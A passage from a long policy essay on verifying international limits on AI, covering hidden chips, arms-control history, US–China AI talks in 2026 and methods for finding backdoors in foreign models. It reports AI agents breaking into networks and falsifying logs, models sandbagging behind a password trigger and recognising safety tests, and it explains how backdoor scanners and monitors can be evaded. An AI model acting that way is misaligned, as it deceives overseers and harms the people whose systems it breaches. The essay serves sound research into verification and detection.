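The more worrying weakness is that the operator can secretly train a model while the Verifier is making the reference recording of permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every instance of one kind of hidden training, which ran alongside permitted work, with no sign that anything was wrong.

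### Hidden chips and small experiments

Recorders and sensors are useless on chips the Verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a hidden data centre would have to be to escape the usual detection methods. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

A site with 10,000 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants visible in satellite images. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. A study based on open sources concludes that states could find most sites down to about 10,000 chips if nobody was trying to hide them, but that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if they were deliberately hidden. The 10,000 figure rests on that study alone, and intelligence agencies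 may do better.

How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 10,000 hidden chips would reach the lower limit in about three days and the higher one in about eight years. Satellites could therefore do a lot to enforce the higher limit but very little to enforce the lower one. Any limit would probably also have to fall over time, as better algorithms get more out of each operation.

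The Oxford team assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites. This is a problem for the team's "yes" on data centres, because a cheat could do the same, and states can't find small sites. The team relies on intelligence agencies and other outside checks to expose undeclared sites.

Tracking chips from the factory is more promising. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced logic chips, three make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If inspectors followed every new chip from the start, states would only have to search for the chips already in circulation when the agreement began. Of the 20.2 million such chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The pair expect that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

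Limits on AI research would be harder to verify than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 methods that might help. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

He therefore relies mostly on people, especially whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, to find secret projects. There are precedents, such as a US programme that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, although none has ever done so. Inspectors could also catch some banned research later, when somebody tried to use it in a large training run on monitored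 chips. But the human methods will probably get weaker as AI systems take over more of the research, because projects will have fewer staff who could become whistleblowers.

### What exists and what needs development

The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Usable now, if the host lets inspectors in |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Usable now, but of uncertain effectiveness |
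| Confidential computing | Available on some AI chips, but probably not secure against a capable state |
| Detecting training from a chip's current | Tested by Kimpson on one chip |
| Recording all of a data centre's traffic | Designed by Cankaya and colleagues, but not built |
| Proof of training | Needs research and development |
| Mutually verified data centre | Needs research and development |

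Confidential computing is a chip feature that lets two parties run a program both have approved, using data that each keeps hidden from the other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it in safety tests with Anthropic. The Oxford team offers it as an alternative to recording hardware, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones an international treaty would need most, including proof of training and meters built into chips, are also the least mature. It cites an estimate that security features on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

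The three groups differ more about timing than about methods. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research, while the Oxford team thinks recording hardware outside the chips might take only months to design, build and install. Months seem plausible for a working device, but much less plausible for one that two rival armies would rely on for their security, particularly as the Oxford team knows of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hackers.

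Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet. A state willing to let inspectors live on site and examine its code could prove a great deal today.

### Where opacity returns

A limit on training operations is usually a substitute for a limit on what a model can do. Suppose a treaty directly banned any model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Commitments and re-runs could prove which model the Verifier had tested and that it scored 20% on a test of dangerous knowledge, but not that the same model would never score 80%.

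A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because another user might get more out of the same model with a better prompt or extra training. Scher says it isn't currently feasible to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve all the security problems, because the science of testing models is at an early stage.

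A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A government could train a model to fail the test unless the prompt contained a password. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't help, since the model would fail any question that came without the password. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if its developer never intended this. Scher notes that current tests aren't robust against models that can do this, and he would treat the test results only as a reason to investigate further.

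The training record helps a little, because it should contain the examples that taught the model its password. But there may be very few of them. If they made up 0.01% of the data, an inspector who looked at 3,200 random items would have only about a 27% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognize it as suspicious. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it.

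A government deciding whether to connect its air defences to a partner's model could use these methods to confirm which data went into the model and that the copy it received was the one that passed the tests. But it would still have no proof that the model was free of hidden functions.

States can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a different rule. Scher gives the example of a treaty to prevent models from automating AI research. Besides testing for that ability, the treaty could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data, which inspectors could measure. But a rule like this might ban harmless models and still allow a dangerous one. Baker and colleagues accept that a state can comply with a technical rule without achieving its purpose, and they leave writing better rules to others.

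## The view that rivalry and secrecy come first

Nearly every method of checking compliance needs some help from the inspected state, even if only permission to fit a recorder to a cable. Governments often refuse. On the third view, this refusal comes first and causes much of the opacity. Rivals hide their AI systems because they fear what the other side would do with the knowledge. They have long hidden aircraft factories and missile plants for the same reason, although the workings of aircraft and missiles are not considered inherently opaque.

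### The security dilemma

Suppose a country builds anti-aircraft missiles only to protect its cities. Its neighbour notices that the country could now start a war without fearing an air raid in return, and buys more bombers. The country responds by building more missiles, and both governments end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. It can trap two governments that both want peace, because neither can be sure that the other does.

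AI fits this pattern well. A government can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's. A rival that could read every weight in the model would learn that it can be used for both, but not which one the government was planning.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

Inspections seem to remove the need for trust, because secret arming would be pointless if each side could immediately see the other doing it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states still make so few agreements that rely on inspections. A state that wants to prove it isn't arming can let the other side look, so if an arsenal stays hidden, its government has chosen to hide it.

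Their explanation is that inspectors inevitably see more than the treaty covers. Somebody who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns what else is there and how best to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough openness for the inspecting state to catch cheating, but not so much that the state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. Because of this transparency-security tradeoff, no agreement is possible when catching cheating requires more openness than that upper limit allows.

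In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and the other watches it. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its word when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. *G* is what the state would gain from the new weapons, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and *S* is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying. The left side is a cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

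In a hypothetical case where λ is 0.2, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2, a cheat can expect to gain 18. If *S* is 30 and nobody is watching, its expected loss is only 0.2 × 30 = 6, so it cheats. When τ reaches 0.5, the expected loss rises to 0.6 × 30 = 18, and cheating no longer brings a net gain.

Now suppose that spies and satellites detect 30% of attempts to cheat, and that the first state will cheat unless detection reaches 50%. Inspectors could raise detection to 50%, but they would have to visit so many bases that, once it passed 40%, the inspecting state would know enough to prefer a surprise attack. No amount of inspection would then prevent both cheating and attack. If the inspecting state would attack only above 70%, any level of detection between 50% and 70% would support an agreement.

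In the model, states can do without inspectors when spies and satellites detect enough on their own. States could also always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing militarily useful.

Opacity matters in this account because inspectors who struggle to recognize a violation need more access to reach the same rate of detection, and more access reveals more secrets. But opacity wouldn't prevent an agreement if the extra access were harmless.

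The model fits AI imperfectly because it treats arming as a waste that both sides would like to avoid. That is reasonable for missiles, but a state that limits AI may also give up new medicines and much economic growth. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model doesn't cover costly restrictions on civilian activity. An AI agreement could therefore fail because one side would rather compete, even if inspections were perfect and exposed no secrets. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a similar point about arms control in general: both sides have to be open to a deal in principle before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

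### Iraq's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it continued to obstruct the inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman's explanation draws on research by Gregory Koblentz, who used captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. The United States was trying to bring about Saddam's overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to search them, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

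Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. The United States invaded in 2003, and Iraq turned out to have none.

Coe and Vaynman think that Iraq would otherwise have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and that there would have been no war. This is a lot to conclude from a counterfactual, since a US government that wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade. Their account of the obstruction is more convincing. Koblentz found no evidence for the usual explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, and plenty against it.

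The case is also a warning for Vasile's "IAEA for algorithms". Coe and Vaynman agree that a neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the tradeoff by reporting only whether a state was complying. But American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN team in Iraq, which was meant to be neutral.

### Where states did agree

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Attempts to limit armies and air forces in the same period failed. Britain opposed the inspections such limits required, partly because they would have shown France how poorly prepared Britain was. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". A government whose AI is worse than its allies believe would have the same motive for secrecy.

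The United States and the Soviet Union did accept inspections in 1987, in a treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized they couldn't accept these themselves. The final version allowed much narrower access. It used a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The recorders and neutral data centres proposed for AI are also meant to verify compliance without revealing secrets.

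Politics had also changed. Soviet leaders had decided their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the tradeoff an important obstacle, but it doesn't mean the tradeoff caused all of that spending.

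### Technologies with civilian and military uses

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later examined why the tradeoff is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology has a civilian relative. If the two look alike, inspectors have to come closer to tell them apart. If armies and businesses also use the technology everywhere, inspectors who come closer will see many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and found that agreements followed this pattern:

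| | Military use easy to recognize | Military use hard to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements monitored from a distance or through limited inspections | Satellites since about 1970, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

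The main exception in the bottom right corner is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors to enforce the ban.

Satellites show how a technology can become harder to control. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could tell which Soviet ones were scientific. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without setting up inspections. A decade later, armed forces and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also wreck it. American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. One obstacle was that Moscow wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle.

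In June 1979, while the first of those efforts was making no progress, the same two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles. They were rivals in both negotiations, so rivalry alone can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. This supports Vasile's argument, because it means the nature of a technology can decide whether enemies cooperate.

Vaynman and Volpe expect that armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything, and that the signs of what a system is for will be hidden inside it. They suggest that states regulate what people do with AI instead of trying to limit the technology, even though states would then discover violations only after the damage was done.

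Their prediction goes beyond their evidence, since AI isn't one of the 24 technologies. They deliberately left out technologies that only support other weapons. They also assume that inspectors would have to examine the AI systems themselves, whereas the researchers who want to verify limits on computing would mostly count and monitor chips.

More interpretable models would make military uses easier to recognize, but they would also reveal more sensitive information to inspectors, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

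### How distrust produces opacity

In Vasile's argument, states begin with models that nobody can verify, and distrust follows. The history of arms control suggests that the order can also run the other way:

1. Two states are rivals, so each expects the other to exploit whatever it learns.
2. Each hides its AI systems.
3. Neither can verify what the other is doing.
4. Each takes the other's secrecy as a sign of bad intentions and becomes more suspicious.

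Vasile's argument starts at step 3. Both accounts can be true at once, because the suspicion in step 4 makes each state hide more.

Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, but it doesn't say why. It also thinks the United States has no incentive to bind its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. If this is right, verification between the two countries fails before it matters whether the weights are readable.

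Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published the weights of some of their best models for anyone to download, so Beijing apparently doesn't always object to outsiders seeing weights. It presumably wants to protect unpublished models and the methods used to train them.

Vasile's remedy might work here as the sensor did at the missile plant, but only if a suspicious rival could rely on the explanations.

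### Misunderstanding between cultures

Some distrust may have a simpler cause: people in different countries misread each other. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that people often underestimate the role of misunderstandings, relative to fundamental disagreements, in undermining trust.

One example from ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues is China's social credit system, which Vasile uses to illustrate a clash of values. Western accounts often describe it as a single platform that rates all 1.4 billion Chinese citizens. The paper cites scholars who describe a set of separate schemes, in which financial institutions give most of the scores and many measures target fraud and corruption in local government. It also reports that widely quoted American figures for China's public spending on AI research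 may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Chinese observers also make mistakes, such as treating American attitudes to privacy as typical of the whole West.

The remedies they propose include translating important documents and exchanging researchers. These might reduce distrust without anybody having to understand a neural network better.

The paper draws on a 2019 workshop of academics from Britain, China and Japan and doesn't measure how much distrust comes from misunderstanding. It also lists political tension between the United States and China as a source of mistrust, and two governments can both want to be ahead even when they understand each other.

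### The American and Chinese disputes of 2026

More interpretable models would probably have settled few of the disputes between the United States and China in 2026.

In the weeks before a late-September summit in Washington, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models, and threatened sanctions, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, so it works even if the original is a black box. Better methods of examining the inside of models might help establish whether a company had used distillation. But if models also gave fuller explanations of their answers, copying might become easier, because there would be more to train on.

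Beijing has accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook" by restricting exports of AI chips. Both countries value a lead in AI and are competing for it. Donald Trump's position is "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. The race is also close. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores in early October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. A Chinese model would be just as strong a competitor if everyone could understand how it worked. American officials also worry that China's armed forces will use the chips, but to settle that question, officials would need to know who was using the chips and for what.

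Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, saying that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. To check Bessent's version, an outsider would have to know what orders officers receive and who approves a strike, information that the model's weights wouldn't contain.

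In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections. This earlier promise fits badly with Vasile's argument that states cooperate on AI only if they can verify what their partners are doing. One explanation, based on Coe and Vaynman's model, is that neither government had much to gain from letting a machine launch its missiles, so the temptation to cheat was small and there was little need for monitoring. A less generous explanation is that the promise was easy to make because nobody could check whether they kept it.

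Trump and Xi also agreed in September to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither was willing to slow AI development, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

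Unofficial meetings between experts, which diplomats call Track Two, have helped. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in them, told KPBS that the promise on nuclear weapons was possible only because of years of quiet discussion. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, said that participants can speak more candidly because they don't have to reach a public consensus. Track Two can correct the kind of misunderstanding that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a Chinese participant in a long-running series of meetings, wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. But Scott Kennedy, who takes part in another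 series, told KPBS that the meetings can't make up for a lack of leadership from governments.

Vasile's argument is hard to test on the United States and China because their intense rivalry could hide any effect of opacity. Their disputes therefore provide little evidence about why friendlier governments might decline to share AI.

### Accident or attack?

Opacity matters much more when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, breaks into foreign networks, as happened in 2026. Nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. Channel 4 News reports that this happened in June and that OpenAI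 didn't tell the government until September because it had discovered the breach only in August.

OpenAI said its agents had done things it didn't intend. Australia, an American ally, could accept that explanation. Beijing might not have if the portal had been Chinese. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Channel 4 News that when two countries distrust each other, people can't know whether something has gone wrong with a model or somebody has acted deliberately.

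Somebody usually chooses the target of an ordinary hacking program, or at least releases the program. An AI agent may choose a target that nobody gave it, so a state can now believably claim that its AI acted by itself, even if the state ordered the attack.

More interpretable models would help only partly. An investigator who could read the agent's weights might find that it was prone to breaking rules, but the weights would not show what its operators had told it to do. To learn that, the victim would need the agent's instructions and logs, which are on computers in the other country. Since agents can falsify logs, even an honest government might be unable to prove its innocence.

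The September agreement deals with this problem by having one government tell the other when an agent has escaped, without having to show anyone the model. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

A message can still be informative even though a guilty government could use the channel to lie. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 30% chance that a break-in was deliberate. It expects the other government to report 90% of real accidents promptly, and to claim an accident after 30% of attacks. The chance that the break-in was deliberate then falls to 12.5% if a message arrives and rises to 75% if none does. The message would be more convincing if it explained how to stop the agent, because a real attacker wouldn't want to reveal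 that.

Silence from the US government is the greater danger in this example. If an American company took two months to notice what its agents had done in China, the government would have nothing to report in the meantime, and Beijing could easily mistake that ignorance for guilt. The channel therefore depends on how closely companies monitor their own agents.

Opacity has also given the two governments a shared problem to discuss. Neither can fully predict or control its own AI agents, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests that their experts could compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they detect a test, according to China Daily. An incident channel is needed largely because AI agents do not always do what their makers intend.

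It isn't clear how much of the channel exists yet. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu said the real questions were whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The statements about the meeting that Rediff quotes answer neither question.

The two countries' defence departments held the first meeting of a separate working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. They already had a hotline, which Beijing suspended in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since. Beijing could suspend an AI channel in the same way, most likely during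 a crisis, when either side would be quickest to mistake an accident for an attack.

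## Can a hidden function in a foreign model be found?

Vasile's claim that nobody can verify an opaque model is most plausible when the danger is a hidden function. Counting chips won't reveal one, and a dishonest maker would deny that it exists. But in 2026 researchers became fairly good at finding hidden functions that they or their colleagues had put into small language models, provided they could examine the weights. It is much less certain that they could find a function hidden by a government that had studied their methods.

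### Why ordinary testing can miss it

The obvious way to check a model is to try it on many inputs. If it misbehaves on a fraction *p* of possible inputs, *n* random tests have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of showing the misbehaviour at least once. For a 95% chance, an inspector needs about 3/*p* tests. A computer can run the 300 tests needed for a fault that appears on one input in 100, or the 300,000 needed for one that appears on one in 100,000.

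A hidden function can be triggered far more rarely. Suppose only one five-token phrase triggers it, and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible phrases of that length. An inspector who tried phrases at random would need about 10²³ tests for a 95% chance of finding the right one, which would take around three million years at a billion tests a second.

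Testing can reassure a buyer that accidental faults are rare. If 300,000 realistic tests produce no failure, the buyer can be fairly confident that the model will fail less than once in 100,000 uses, and may accept that risk. But this reasoning assumes that the model will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in the tests. Whoever built a hidden function knows what triggers it and can create that condition on the day of an attack, so the function could be nearly certain to activate in a war even if testing had almost no chance of revealing it.

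Inspectors can guess what a hostile maker would want and test for that instead of testing at random. This works much better for one of Vasile's two examples of a corrupted targeting model than for the other. If the model ignores one class of aircraft, an inspector who shows it 200 pictures of each of 100 classes will notice after at most 20,000 tests. If the model fails when it detects a particular electronic-warfare signal, the inspector has to think of that signal, and there are far too many possible signals to try.

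Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a hidden function that no feasible number of queries will reveal, and that in certain simple kinds of network even an inspector who has the weights can't detect it.

### What more access allows

| What the inspector has | What the inspector can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Test chosen inputs and compare the answers | Finding a condition that nobody thought to try |
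| The weights | Run any number of tests in private, scan for traces of a trigger, and watch the model's internal activity | Ruling out a function designed to escape the scan, and learning why a behaviour is there |
| Training data and records | Search for examples that don't belong, and re-run parts of the training | Recognizing a few harmful examples among billions, and confirming that the records are complete |

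An inspector who can only query a model is in a weak position because the model usually runs on the owner's computers. The owner can see every question, and the inspector has to trust that the same model will be answering next year. An inspector who has a copy of the weights avoids both problems.

Few governments would get the training data as well, which many older detection methods need. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that most existing defences require information an inspector of a finished model can't have: the poisoned training data, the form of the trigger (the input that activates the hidden function), or labelled examples of the bad behaviour.

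### Microsoft's scanner

A team at Microsoft set out to do without all of these. The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe needs only the model's files. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it carry on writing. It does this with 510 different settings. Models with a hidden function tend to repeat pieces of the training examples that created it, often including the trigger.
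2. It picks out the strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of some ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model process the string separately from the question, give more predictable answers, and depart from what it would usually write.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

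The team tested the scanner on 47 models with hidden functions, 45 of which it had made itself. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat one hostile sentence whatever the user had asked, and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It did not wrongly flag any of the 13 models without hidden functions.

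The scanner found 41 of 47, or 87%. In the earlier air-defence example, with a possible loss of 100, catching more than about 57% of a wary partner's bad models was enough to change the government's decision. Microsoft's scanner already meets that standard, so verification should not be called impossible. But the 87% was measured on hidden functions that researchers built without trying to defeat this scanner.

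Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. To show that the rate was below 1%, the team would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

A false alarm would do less diplomatic damage here than in the earlier example. When the scanner flags a model, it also produces a phrase that changes the model's behaviour. The accusing government can give the phrase to its partner, who can type it in and see what happens. After a clean result, one government can show the other only that the scanner found nothing.

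Access to the weights made a large difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with ICLScan, a method designed for models that an inspector can only query. Of the 36 models for which they report both results, their scanner found 31 and ICLScan found 13, even though they had told ICLScan exactly which behaviour to look for.

Hidden functions also turned out to be easier to set off than the calculation with five-token phrases suggests, because part of the trigger is often enough. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, so an inspector who tried each token in the vocabulary would have had a good chance of success. Some larger models responded readily to three of the five tokens, while others needed something closer to the full phrase.

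### What the scanner can't do

Microsoft says the scanner is no "silver bullet" and recommends using it as one defence among several. It doesn't work on models offered only as an online service. It is best at finding triggers that produce one fixed response, and Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly studied triggers that are fixed phrases. It may miss triggers that depend on context, such as the subject of a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues also accept that someone who knew how the scanner worked could make a hidden function harder to find, and they offer no formal guarantee.

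Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily part of a trigger would activate its hidden function, but the largest model they tested had only 14 billion weights. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, almost 50 times as many.

The team tested only language models, whereas the submarine detector sorts sounds and a targeting model sorts images. Neither writes text, so neither could recite its training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues think older methods may work on models with few possible answers. These methods search for a trigger by working backwards from each answer the model can give, which is feasible when a model chooses between ten types of vehicle but hopeless when the answer could be any of 32,000 tokens. However, they generally assume something about the form of the trigger, which a saboteur wouldn't reveal.

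### Other ways to search the weights

Microsoft's approach depends on the model having memorized the examples that created its hidden function. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for this memorization in a model of their own and found only weak evidence, as just one of 512 samples was related to the hidden function.

They instead compare the suspect model with one they trust. They train the trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns to reproduce the activity those prompts produce, but not activity that depends on a condition absent from all of them. Then they give both models 5,180 other prompts and check where the two differ most.

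One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The two models differed most on obsessive prompts, but also noticeably on prompts that came close. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could therefore notice odd behaviour around Harry Potter and investigate further. The method was scored from 0 to 1 on how near the top of its ranking the relevant prompts came. It scored 0.78 on this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It also worked on a behaviour the researchers hadn't created, scoring 0.54 on politically censored topics in Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

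They also tried to train a model to evade the comparison, but report that they couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the hidden function too. This is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of evasion. They also deliberately included a few groups of prompts that were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure military signal. To check a model this way, a government also needs at least one other model that it already trusts.

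In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar (2026) looks for a trigger without running the suspect model, by calculating a statistic from its weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked token came from the trigger. The models were tiny, at around 360 million weights each. The method did worse against eight models trained to defeat it. The weights of all eight still contained traces of the trigger, but it no longer came top of the overall ranking, and Khilar hasn't fixed this weakness.

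Searching the other way, from a bad action back to its cause, seems harder. A government might know which action it fears, such as a model shutting down air defences, and want to learn what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried this for triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. Using tools that examine the model's internals, they recovered the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

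A government that finds a hidden function may still be unable to remove it and keep the model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching off many of them rarely stopped the change of language, because other parts of the model controlled it. Retraining is also unreliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which standard safety training failed to remove hidden functions, and one form of it made them harder to detect.

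### Where interpretability stands

All these methods look for signs of a hidden function without explaining the model as a whole. A full explanation would let scientists predict what the model would do under any condition. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but this proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

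According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more practical problems. So two of the best-equipped teams in the field, both with full access to their own companies' models, no longer make a complete explanation their main aim, and a foreign inspector is unlikely to produce one soon.

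Less ambitious tools have had more success. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an Anthropic tool that turns a model's internal activity into English. One part of the tool writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training improves both parts until the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain real information about the activity.

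Anthropic used the tool on its model Claude Opus 4.6 in an invented scenario in which an engineer planned to shut the model down. The model never mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test, but the tool's descriptions included "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognized a test, while the model hardly ever mentioned this in its written reasoning. This information would be useful to an inspector worried about sandbagging.

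But the tool shows only what happens inside a model while it handles a particular input. If nobody enters the trigger, the hidden function stays inactive and the tool may show nothing unusual. Such tools are therefore better for monitoring a model in use than for establishing beforehand that it is safe. An alarm at the moment of misbehaviour could be early enough for a coding assistant, but in air defences it could come when the missiles are already in the air. Lindsey's team says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on this kind of tool, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

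Some researchers are more optimistic about fully understanding models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire announced that people can now understand most of the individual units in models with up to trillions of weights. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of the units he looked at had one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a solid contribution but overstated in some ways, and doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. An inspector would still have to work out what the units do together, and a hidden function might involve only a few of them.

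### DeepSeek and Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike found a conditional behaviour in a real foreign model, DeepSeek-R1, without using any of these tools. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the company's researchers asked the model to write code and mentioned in passing who the code was for.

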